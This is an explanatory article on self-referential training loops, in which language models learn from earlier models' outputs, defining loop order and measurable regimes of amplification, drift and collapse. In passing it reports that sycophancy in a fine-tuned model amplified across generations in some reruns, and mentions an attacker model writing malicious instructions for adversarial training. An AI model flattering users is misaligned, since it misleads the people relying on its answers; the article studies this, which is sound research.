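# Training AI models on their own outputs: loops of order k, and how they amplify, drift or collapse

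## How a model's outputs come to be used in training

In a self-referential training loop, developers train an AI model on text, labels or judgements that earlier models in the same line produced. Each round of training and the resulting model make up one generation. Researchers study these loops because quirks and errors in one generation can pass into the next. Over several generations, a tendency may grow, behaviour may drift, or the models may lose variety and accuracy. Other loops stay stable, and some improve the model. Such loops are now an ordinary part of how companies build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

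### Language models and their training

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token in light of the tokens before it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

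Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $x_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

To produce text, a computer draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and because it involves chance, the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how much chance enters by making each token's probability $p_i$ proportional to $p_i^{1/\tau}$. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Text sampled at low temperature therefore contains less unusual material than the model could produce, which affects any model trained on that text.

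Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives high probability to a very large body of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to imitate, such as questions paired with good answers.

Imitation needs good examples, but it is often easier to recognise a better answer than to write one. In those cases developers use preference labels, which are judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. A label can come from a person or from a judge, which is a model that compares or scores answers. Nobody can label every answer a model might give, so developers commonly use the labels they have to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a labeller would rate any new answer.

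In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, a reward model or an automatic check (such as a software test) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied a model released that September, describes using reinforcement learning to train the company's models to reason at length before they reply. In this kind of training, the model itself always produces the text, and only the score can come from elsewhere. Practitioners group fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together as post-training.

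### Examples that a model writes

In the most direct case, developers deliberately prompt an existing model, keep its answers and train a new model on them. This material is usually called synthetic data, which Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, defines broadly as any training data that comes in some part from another AI model. When the existing model is stronger than the new one, people in the field call the process distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

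Companies used to disclose little about their use of model outputs in training. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. It also lists specialised models, some from OpenAI and some from third parties, that may supply examples of instruction following, reasoning, coding and safe behaviour. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic data, part of it from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family lists the Gemini 3 models themselves as the source of synthetic data. The family includes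 later releases such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, so some of its members have supplied training data for their own family.

All three companies train on model-written data, but none discloses what share of its training data that makes up. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades these summaries, has generally been unimpressed with them. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 summary a C and a D+. The group found 80 summaries in all, and 46 models that appear to need one and have none.

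Open projects publish how much synthetic data they use, and the amounts have grown quickly. Lambert puts Stanford Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset from 2023, at about 10 million tokens. Tülu 3 reached about 500 million in 2024, and OpenThoughts 3 about 10 billion in 2025. Even OpenThoughts 3 is tiny compared with the pretraining corpora of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. But fine-tuning data influences a model more than its size suggests, because it teaches the model how to answer.

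Model-written text can also enter training through conversations with users and through adversarial training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all list chats among their possible training data, subject to privacy settings or consent, and Anthropic also includes data from its own employees' use of unreleased models. Chat logs contain both the model's replies and the user's words, and the companies do not specify which they train on. For adversarial training, OpenAI uses an automated attacker model, GPT-Red, to write malicious instructions, and then trains its main models to resist them.

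### Answers that a model ranks

In preference training, earlier models can either write the candidate answers that someone then ranks or do the ranking themselves, as *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) describes. If a model writes the candidates, the labeller can only choose among the answers it sampled. A model that ranks answers can determine which way the next model's behaviour moves, even if it wrote none of them.

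Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback, and according to Lambert, such feedback has since become the default. Developers still use human feedback too. Google lists human preference data in the post-training of Gemini 3 Pro, and Lambert reports that the leading laboratories regard their human labels as a competitive advantage. He also points to research in which the best results came from sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. Anthropic's summary mentions preference data but not who supplied the preferences, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Claude Opus 5's feedback came from people and how much from models.

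The role of models in this part of training is probably still growing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said this was its first model whose training other models had a significant role in supervising (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). "Supervising" could mean scoring answers, watching a training run for faults, or both.

### Text that a model filters or rewrites

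Developers discard much of the data they collect, and they use models to help choose what to drop. A classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those on the wrong side of a threshold. OpenAI lists model-based classifiers among its possible tools for removing unlawful material. Anthropic lists filtering and scoring for the same purpose, and Google filters for quality as well as safety, though neither company specifies how much of this work models do. Even if humans wrote all the remaining text, its composition still depends on the filter. If the filter is a model from the same line as the one being trained, this is another way for one generation to influence the next.

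A model might go further and rewrite the text, turning a rough web page into a clean explanation or a set of questions and answers, with the aim of keeping the facts and replacing the wording. There is little evidence of how much the large companies do this. OpenAI says it augments its data in "formats" where specialised material is scarce, which could include rewriting, but none of the three summaries explicitly describes the practice. Lambert mentions it only in passing, as a feature of more complex pipelines that edit a model's answers before training on them.

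### Why developers do it

The most obvious reason to train on a model's outputs is cost. Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than a cent from a model. Models also produce labels much faster, so a team can run more experiments. Lambert thinks models became reliable enough to write or supervise training data only with GPT-4, released in 2023, and that less capable systems such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 were not. He now thinks that models are better than most human writers at producing fine-tuning examples at scale.

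Consistency is another reason to use model labels, but it has a drawback. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. People disagree with one another and make careless errors, but such errors tend to cancel as labels accumulate. A model judge that slightly favours long answers will keep favouring them, so collecting more labels from it won't correct the bias. In a loop, this kind of error may carry over from one round to the next.

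Another reason for training on model outputs is the limited supply of human text. Xie and Hu describe the pool of available training data as steadily shrinking, but give no figure. OpenAI's narrower version of this reason is easier to accept. It uses synthetic data in domains, languages and tasks where specialised material is comparatively scarce. The company also pays for new human work, including material from experienced professionals that represents real office tasks.

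Two further reasons help explain why developers so often use outputs from their own line of models. First, a laboratory with the best model has no stronger teacher. Second, some newer forms of distillation train the student to match the teacher's probabilities token by token, which requires both models to divide text into tokens in the same way. Lambert notes that this is usually true of models from one laboratory's family but often not of models from different laboratories.

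### AI-written pages gathered from the web

The remaining route doesn't require anyone to decide to train on model outputs. People publish AI-written text on the web, crawlers collect it, and it enters the next pretraining corpus. OpenAI and Anthropic both list Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among their sources. Both also run their own crawlers. The data for OpenAI's 2026 models includes pages collected as late as May 2026, and the data for Anthropic's includes pages from as late as July 2026.

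In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that a commercial detector classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from about zero before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025 and ran the detector on the longest paragraph of each English page. The share would be different if they had counted all pages instead of new ones.

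The best current estimate for the web as a whole, including old pages, is that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. It comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' false alarms and misses. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

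Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a much lower figure for almost the same moment. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, also drawn from Common Crawl. Likely causes of the gap are that Pew did not correct for the detector's errors and that the two teams had different rules about which pages to include. The restriction to English cannot explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. The estimate for all pages is uncertain by a factor of more than two. Estimates for recent pages agree better. Pew found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release, close to the result of Dolezal and colleagues. As long as the AI share is higher among new pages than old ones, the overall share will keep rising,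 even if the mix of new pages stays constant.

AI text is unevenly spread across the web, however, and a training corpus is not a random sample of it. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how well other important sites link to them. In the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least-connected group of small businesses and personal sites. Pew found AI text on about 10% of .com pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who favours well-linked and institutional sources will therefore collect less AI text than the headline figures suggest, though how much less is unknown.

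The AI text that does get through differs measurably from human writing. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, with an average similarity score 33% higher, and that their average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high. They found no significant link between the growth of AI text and factual errors. Some of the models' writing habits are already visible across the web as a whole. In Pew's samples, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in January 2023 to 11.2 in January 2026.

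Dolezal and colleagues expect this route to affect pretraining but mostly not post-training, which relies mainly on newly made data. It also differs from the deliberate routes because model-written text on the open web comes from many companies' models, and only some of it comes from the line of models that a given developer is about to extend. They consider it an open question whether text from other lines does the same damage as a model's own.

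## What a self-referential training loop is, and what its order counts

Deliberate synthetic data, model-written labels and AI text from the web all fit one formal description. Number the models in a line $M_0$, $M_1$, $M_2$ and so on, where $M_0$ is the starting model and each later one results from one more round of training. To produce generation $t$, developers put together training data $D_t$ and train on it:

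$$D_t = F(Y_{t-1}, Y_{t-2}, \dots, Y_{t-k}, H_t), \qquad M_t = \text{Train}(W_t, D_t)$$

$Y_{t-1}$ is everything the previous model contributed, whether answers, preference labels, scores or decisions about which documents to keep, and $Y_{t-2}$ is what the model before it contributed. $H_t$ is outside information, anything in the training signal that the line of models did not produce, such as human text or the result of a software test. $F$ is the developers' recipe for combining these, and $W_t$ is the weights from which training starts. The process is a self-referential training loop of order $k$ if $k$ is at least 1. When $k$ is 0, the training signal contains only outside information, which is ordinary training.

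### Counting the order

The order $k$ is the number of preceding generations whose outputs enter the next model's training directly. In a first-order loop ($k = 1$), $M_5$ learns from the outputs of $M_4$ and of no earlier model. In a third-order loop ($k = 3$), $M_5$ learns from the outputs of $M_4$, $M_3$ and $M_2$, and for $M_6$ the developers replace $M_2$'s outputs with $M_5$'s. If they keep every generation's outputs, $M_5$ learns from all five models before it and $M_6$ from all six, so $k$ equals the generation number $t$ and grows with each generation.

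The order counts only the earlier models whose outputs a model trains on directly. In a first-order loop, a habit of $M_1$ can still reach $M_5$, but only if $M_2$, $M_3$ and $M_4$ each reproduce it. In a fourth-order loop, $M_5$ can learn the habit from $M_1$'s own text.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models*, write the training data as a weighted mixture. With their generations renumbered to match the ones above, the distribution that $M_t$ learns from is

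$$p_t = \alpha_t\, p_{\text{real}} + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \beta_{t,j}\, q_j$$

where $p_{\text{real}}$ is the distribution of real data, $q_j$ is the distribution of $M_j$'s outputs, and the weights $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_{t,j}$ add up to 1. A third-order loop might give 0.4 to the latest model, 0.2 and 0.1 to the two before it, and 0.3 to real data. In what Fu and colleagues call the full synthetic cycle, the latest model has a weight of 1 and everything else has zero, so the order is one. In their balanced cycle, real data and every earlier model get equal weights of $1/(t+1)$. The order is then $t$, and the real share falls from a half for $M_1$ to a tenth for $M_9$.

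The order doesn't take into account a model's weight in the mixture, so a model with a weight of 0.001 adds as much to the order as one with a weight of 0.4. The mixture formula covers only examples, so a judge that labels other people's text but contributes none of its own would have no weight in the mixture, though it still counts towards the order.

Counting the order of a loop that keeps returning to one old model requires a convention. Roe and colleagues ran a loop with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In their standard version, the chosen answers come from the previous generation and the rejected ones always come from the initial model. It makes more sense to call this a first-order loop with a fixed reference, because the initial model never changes and no history accumulates. Under a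 literal count, the order would grow with each generation as the initial model got further back. Roe and colleagues also tried a variant in which the rejected answers come from the model two generations back. This is a true second-order loop, a type that is rare in the literature.

For commercial models, the order depends on what counts as a generation. If each release is a generation, GPT-6 Astra has an order of at least three, because its training data includes synthetic data from three earlier GPT models. The order is probably higher, since its web data will also include text from older OpenAI models. At the other extreme, *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) analyses a model that retrains each time a single new output joins its dataset, so each output is a generation.

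### Names in the literature

Researchers mostly use other names for these loops. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) uses the term "self-consuming training loop", which is now common. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, prefer "autophagous", meaning self-eating. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, use "self-training" for repeated training on a model's own text, and Roe and colleagues use "iterative finetuning". Other terms include "recursive training" and "closed-loop learning".

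None of these names fixes the order. The original definition of an autophagous process requires only that each model's training data include samples from earlier models, without specifying how many. In that paper, the "fully synthetic loop" could draw on any of the earlier generations, although the image experiment illustrating it used only the latest. Some of the same researchers restated the definition in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues, 2024), where the fully synthetic loop drew only on the previous generation. Two results about "the fully synthetic loop" could therefore concern loops of different orders.

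No paper on training loops seems to define order in the sense used here. The closest is *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (Fackeldey and Schütte, 2026), a mathematical study of drug discovery. In the process it analyses, a model proposes molecules, a scoring function rates them, the best $N$ of the old pool and the new proposals survive, and the model retrains. The paper distinguishes three kinds of memory: single-step, where the model learns from the current pool; $m$-step, where it learns from the last $m$ pools; and full. Memory depth is not quite the same as order, because a good molecule can stay in the pool indefinitely. A model with single-step memory may still be learning in round 50 from a molecule the first model proposed.

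Their analysis does give a good reason to count generations, though. Fackeldey and Schütte prove that with $m$-step memory, the last $m$ pools form a Markov chain, a random process in which the present state fixes the probabilities of the next one. Older pools add nothing to the prediction. Mathematicians already use "order" this way: in a Markov chain of order $k$, the last $k$ states hold everything relevant to the next. (Whether deeper memory helps is a separate matter, and in their setting it can either speed up the search or slow it down.)

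As "order" is used here, a loop in which $M_{t-1}$ both writes the answers and judges them has order one. The term could also reasonably mean the number of roles a model plays, which would make the same loop second-order.

### What the order does not determine

Two loops of the same order can use model outputs differently, as examples, labels, rewards or filters. One loop can use outputs in several of these roles, and those outputs can come from different generations. If the previous model generates the answers and the one before it evaluates them, the loop has order two.

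Loops also differ in what passes from one generation to the next besides data. In a reset loop, each generation starts again from the same base model. *Break Step* (2026) uses one on small public models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, the current model continues 4,200 prompts, a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base weights on them, so only text carries over. Alemohammad and colleagues and Fu and colleagues go further and train every generation from scratch.

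In a continued loop, each generation starts from the previous one's weights, so $W_t$ is $M_{t-1}$ itself. The previous generation can then influence the next through both its outputs and its weights, which carry traces of all earlier training. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses a control to separate the effects of synthetic data from those of continued training in general. One chain trains each generation on text from the previous model. The control chain starts from the same model and gets the same amount of training, but on fresh real text each time. Because the control chain passes on only its weights, its order is zero and it is not a self-referential loop.

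The rule for handling old data is closely related to the order but not identical to it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard rules. Under replace, the training set is only the newest synthetic data, $X_t = \hat{X}_t$, so the order is one. Under accumulate, developers add the new synthetic data to everything they already have, $X_t = X_{t-1} \cup \hat{X}_t$, and the order grows with $t$. A compromise, accumulate-subsample, keeps the whole pool but trains on a fixed-size random sample of it. The order still grows, but each old generation's share shrinks.

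A loop can also keep the human data and discard the old synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) treats this as a separate scheme, in which each model trains on the original real data and the latest model's outputs. That loop is first-order even though some of its data dates from the start of the chain.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, argue that accumulate-subsample is closest to real practice. Their evidence is the disclosed training data of the Llama, GPT and Phi families, whose developers reused some older datasets and added new web content. Two successive Phi models, for instance, trained on the same code collections and on model-written "textbook" material. The evidence is thin for recent models, because companies mostly stopped naming their datasets after 2023.

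Finally, loops differ in how much of the signal comes from outside the loop. Alemohammad and colleagues distinguish the fully synthetic loop from a "synthetic augmentation loop", which adds the same fixed set of real data at every generation, and from a "fresh data loop", which adds new real data each time. The case that most resembles the web is the one where new real and new synthetic data arrive together, yet *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), which sorts earlier research in a similar way, finds that this case has had little theoretical attention.

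The outside share of training examples is easy to express as a number. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives real data a weight of 1 and synthetic data a weight of $\lambda$, so the real share is $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is a half when $\lambda = 1$ and a fifth when $\lambda = 4$. There is no such simple measure for labels, rewards and filters. A loop can train entirely on model-written text and still take in a lot of outside information through the scores given to that text.

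The loops introduced so far combine these choices in different ways:

| Loop | Order | Training starts from | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Break Step*, single-model chain | 1 | Fresh copy of the base weights | Prompts and a quality filter |
| *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* | 1 | Previous generation's weights | None after the starting model |
| Fu and colleagues, balanced cycle | $t$ | Scratch | Original real data, in a shrinking share |
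| Alemohammad and colleagues, fresh data loop | Not fixed | Scratch | New real data each generation |
| Roe and colleagues, standard DPO loop | 1 | Previous generation's weights | Prompts and a fixed rule that the newer answer wins |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO variant | 2 | Previous generation's weights | The same |

### Hard cases

Distillation from an unrelated model is not a self-referential loop. Wei and colleagues mention Orca, a language model whose developers fine-tuned it on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those answers are synthetic, but they belong in $H_t$ because Orca's own line did not produce them. Distillation becomes a self-referential loop if the teacher is an earlier model from the same line, as when OpenAI trains on GPT-5.6's outputs, or if the student's text enters the teacher's training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou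 and Su, 2026) raises the second possibility for text that students publish on the web.

When a model revises its own answer, its output feeds back into its input, but its weights stay the same and there is no second generation, so this is not a training loop, however many times it revises. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) studies this kind of feedback in isolation: a language model continues a passage, the oldest tokens drop out of its context, and the model continues again from what it has just written. Revision and training are easy to confuse because the vocabulary doesn't separate them. Chen, Wang and Qu, who surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), complain that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" blur very different processes. Revision becomes part of a training loop if developers save the revised answers and train on them. Some systems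 update their weights while in use, and those also count if they learn from their own outputs.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts is a self-referential training loop, even when a program does all the scoring, because training on those attempts produces the next version. The natural generation here is one round of sampling and updating, so the loop is first-order and continued, with possibly thousands of generations in a single training run. The program's pass or fail verdict provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but that information comes from outside the line of models, unlike a verdict from the previous model. If an earlier model wrote the tests, the verdict is only partly independent.

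When people choose which outputs to publish, the loop remains, but their choices add outside information. *MONAL* (2024) describes these people as filters and transmitters of what models write. They add no text of their own, and picking one answer out of eight adds at most three bits, but the picking can shift the whole distribution. Alemohammad and colleagues treat such "cherry-picking" as a sampling bias $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ of Wei and colleagues) that runs from 1, where the published samples are representative, to 0, where only the most typical ones are published. The people choosing are not fully independent of the models, and Roe and colleagues note that people's preferences may drift towards the habits of the models they use.

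Two companies' models that learn from each other's text form a loop together. Suppose company A trains only on B's outputs and B only on A's. Neither line of models is self-referential on its own, because neither uses its own outputs. But if $A_t = f(B_{t-1})$ and $B_{t-1} = g(A_{t-2})$, then $A_t = f(g(A_{t-2}))$, so A's text comes back to it two rounds later through B. B's text is therefore outside information for A only in name, and it makes sense to treat the two models as one system, which is a first-order loop.

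Wu and colleagues draw such arrangements as a graph, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A model that trains on itself has an arrow back to itself, and a source of real data is a point with no arrows coming in. Whether collapse occurs depends on the shape of the graph. Vu and colleagues analyse a version in which $K$ companies publish equal amounts of text into one shared pool and train on it, so each company's own outputs make up $1/K$ of the new material it trains on.

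The last case is a model that helps draft the principles for training its successor. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. This is a self-referential loop to the extent that the models' contributions survived into the final text, because their outputs then shape $D_t$ even if nobody trains on the document word for word. The order is unknown because the byline does not identify the models. People led the writing, but the outside share is also unknown. Counting words would be a poor way to estimate it, because the constitution is tiny next to a training corpus, but a single sentence from an earlier Claude could affect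 millions of labels if a judge applies the document.

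## Amplification, drift and collapse defined by what is measured

A loop's order, data rule and starting weights aren't enough to predict what it will do to the models. A habit may spread, wander or die out, and researchers often use the same words for different outcomes. A simple model of one habit lets us define each outcome by something an experimenter can measure.

### One habit across generations

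Take any habit that an output either shows or doesn't, such as opening an answer with praise for the user's question. Let $x(t)$ be the share of generation $t$'s outputs that show it. In a first-order loop, the share in the next generation is roughly

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + s\,x(t)\,(1-x(t)) + a\,(h-x(t)) + \text{noise}$$

The noise has mean zero and variance $x(t)(1-x(t))/n$, where $n$ is the number of outputs that developers sample for training. If $s$, $a$ and the noise were all zero, each generation would copy the last exactly.

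The number $s$ is the strength of selection for the habit. If a filter is 20% more likely to keep an output that shows the habit than one that doesn't, $s$ is 0.2. The share after filtering is then $1.2x/(1+0.2x)$, which exceeds $x$ by approximately $0.2\,x(1-x)$. The factor $x(1-x)$ appears because a filter can change the share only if some outputs show the habit and others don't. It is largest when half the outputs show the habit, and zero when all or none do. A negative $s$ means selection against the habit. Selection can come from a judge's preferences or from users' choices about what to publish. A low sampling temperature has a similar effect, but it favours whichever option is already more common.

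The number $a$ is the pull of outside information, and $h$ is the level of the habit in that information. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the training examples is human text, and a share $h$ of that text shows the habit. Then the share of all training data that shows the habit is $(1-a)x + ah = x + a(h-x)$. With $a = 0.1$, $h = 2\%$ and $x = 10\%$, human text lowers the share by 0.8 percentage points in one generation.

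The noise arises because developers train on a finite sample. A model that praises the question 10% of the time will rarely do so in exactly 100 of 1,000 answers, and the next model learns from those answers. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) derives the same variance for simple text models that learn from a public body of text and also write it. If each generation replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of that text, the variance is multiplied by $\alpha^2$, so replacing half the text halves the typical random move.

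At $x = 10\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/1000} \approx 0.0095$, so it typically moves the share by about 0.95 points in a generation. Selection with $s = 0.2$ raises the share by $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.018$, or 1.8 points. The difference grows over time because selection moves the share in the same direction every generation, while random moves partly cancel. Over ten generations, selection alone would take the habit from 10% to about 43%, while noise alone would typically move it about 3 points up or down.

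Selection and outside information can also balance each other. When $s = 0.2$ and 2% of the human text examples show the habit, a pull of $a = 0.1$ lets the habit grow until it levels off at about 52%. A pull of $a = 0.3$ makes it fall from 10% to about 5%.

Without the outside pull, this is a standard equation in population genetics, where $x$ is the share of a population that carries a gene variant. *Longitudinal linked-read sequencing reveals ecological and evolutionary responses* applies it to gut bacteria during antibiotic treatment and lets $s$ vary over time. A training loop may also need a varying $s$, since $s$ will change whenever developers change the judge or the filter.

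The equation treats the habit as independent of all others, but outputs carry many habits at once. If a judge prefers confident answers and confident answers tend to be long, answers will get longer even if the judge is indifferent to length. The equation also applies only to habits with a floor and a ceiling. Length has no natural ceiling, so selection for it need not slow down in the same way. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) models such open-ended traits for image generators. It proves that when selection always favours one end of the range, the average eventually moves by a constant amount per generation, while the variation around it settles at a fixed level.

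### The test with repeated chains

To find out which regime a loop is in, an experimenter can run it many times from the same starting model, with fresh random numbers in each chain, and measure the habit at every generation. The regimes then have these definitions:

- **Amplification** occurs if the average share across chains rises. If it falls, that is decay.
- **Drift** occurs if the average stays where it was and the chains spread apart.
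- **Collapse** occurs if variety shrinks inside each chain.

One measure of variety is the probability that two randomly chosen outputs from the same model differ. For a single habit this is $2x(1-x)$, or 18% at $x = 10\%$. A single habit is too little evidence of collapse, because a model might settle on one way of opening its answers and stay varied in everything else. Experimenters therefore use broader measures, such as the number of distinct four-word phrases divided by the total number. In a full collapse the model also loses accuracy or coherence, and researchers disagree about how much it must lose to count as collapsed.

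| Outcome | Average across chains | Spread between chains | Variety within each chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Rises | Any | Any |
| Decay | Falls | Any | Any |
| Drift | Stays the same | Grows | Shrinks, often very slowly |
| Collapse | Any | Any | Shrinks substantially |
| Maintenance | Stays the same | Stays small | Stays the same |

Biologists use replicate populations in the same way. *Whole-Genome Resequencing of Experimental Populations Reveals Polygenic Basis of Egg-Size Variation*, a study of fruit flies, looked for gene variants whose frequency had moved in the same direction in all three replicates, since these were more likely to be under selection. But with only three replicates, a variant under pure drift would still move the same way in all of them about a quarter of the time.

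Measuring many habits at once can partly make up for having few chains. *Pollution‐Driven Selection in a Non‐Biting Midge* correlates the changes in one replicate with those in another across the whole genome. The correlation is positive if the replicates share a selection pressure and zero if they only drift. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, similarly compare the directions in which the average meaning and style of language models' text moves. Two runs with different random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator) moved in almost exactly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.993, where 1 means identical. They count a difference between two kinds of loop only if it is larger than the distance between these two runs of the same loop.

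A correlation of zero is harder to interpret than a high one because, according to the midge study, it can also arise when each replicate is under its own selection pressure.

### Why one chain is not enough

If selection is weak, with $s = 0.02$, and everything else is unchanged, the average across chains rises from 10% to 11.9% after ten generations, but individual chains typically end about 3 points above or below that. More than a quarter of them end below 10%, even though selection favours the habit. Anyone who ran only one of the chains that ended below 10% would conclude that the habit was declining. The average of 100 chains is uncertain by only about 0.3 points, so it would show the rise clearly.

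A rise in a single chain is just as ambiguous. A habit that goes from 10% to 13% in ten generations fits either selection with $s \approx 0.03$ and no noise, or no selection and an ordinary amount of noise. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, show that with only two measurements the best-fitting explanation is always selection in an infinitely large population, whatever happened. A fit to the start and end of one chain will therefore attribute any change to selection.

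A longer chain does provide some evidence. Feder and colleagues propose a test that needs at least three measurements. It divides each change by the typical size of a random change at that level, then checks whether the results average zero, as they should under drift. *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* explains that linguists have adopted this test to study how words and grammar change. But the test works on a single chain only if the noise in each generation is independent of the noise in the last, and in a training loop this condition can fail without anyone noticing.

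*Break Step* found such a failure in how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, handles random seeds. Setting one seed for a whole batch gave every prompt the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeated those draws in the next generation. Phrases chosen by luck were then chosen again by a wider margin, because training had made them more likely. Within one chain, this looks like selection. But the lucky phrases depend on the seed, so chains with different seeds would favour different phrases, while chains sharing a seed would all favour the same ones and seem to show amplification. The repeated-chain test therefore needs a separate seed for every chain and every request within it.

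Roe and colleagues count a run as amplification if a trait's score, on a scale of 1 to 100, is at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth generation or later. This threshold screens out small fluctuations, but it applies to single runs, so meeting it once doesn't show that the rise would happen again. They reran one qualifying case, a model fine-tuned to be superstitiously optimistic, ten times from the same starting model with new seeds, and none of the reruns reproduced the rise. For a sycophantic model, five of ten reruns did. The original optimistic run looks like a chance result, while the sycophantic one may reflect a real tendency that noise often hides.

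### Regimes that combine or follow one another

Drift turns into collapse if it continues long enough without outside information. Once a habit reaches 0% or 100%, the selection and noise terms are both zero, and only outside information can move it again. (Real language models give almost every token some probability, so a lost habit could in principle return by chance.) *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) describes this end point for chains in which each learner studies a sample from the previous learner: drift stops when no variation is left. If the habit starts at 10% and there is no selection, about one chain in ten ends with the habit in every output, and the rest end without it. The average across chains is still 10%, but all the variation is now between chains instead of within each model.

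How fast this happens depends on the sample size. On average, a chain loses a fraction $1/n$ of its variety in each generation, which is 0.1% with 1,000 outputs and 5% with 20. Outside information limits how far chains separate. With $n = 1{,}000$, if there is a pull of $a = 0.1$ towards human text that shows the habit at the same 10%, the typical spread stays at around 2 percentage points however long the loop runs.

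Amplification can also lead to collapse, although it may increase variety first. As a rare habit grows towards 50%, the outputs become more mixed, and beyond that they become more alike. Roe and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some of their preference-training runs, where outputs became less predictable as a trait grew, then more predictable in the runs that lost coherence.

The signs of different regimes can also appear at different times. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on biographies it had written, and its gender bias in identifying people's occupations grew before its general abilities clearly declined. An experimenter who watches only for the usual signs of collapse could miss amplification that starts earlier.

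### Outcomes that do no harm

Many loops produce none of these problems. In maintenance, the average stays the same and the chains stay close together, as when developers train on large samples that nobody has filtered in favour of the habit. Maintenance makes nothing worse, but if the starting model was sycophantic, its successors are too.

Decay to the base model is typical of reset loops, because fine-tuning usually passes on only part of a trait. If the base model shows a habit at level $b$, and each round of fine-tuning transfers a fraction $r$ of the difference between the previous generation and the base, then

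$$x(t+1) = b + r\,(x(t)-b)$$

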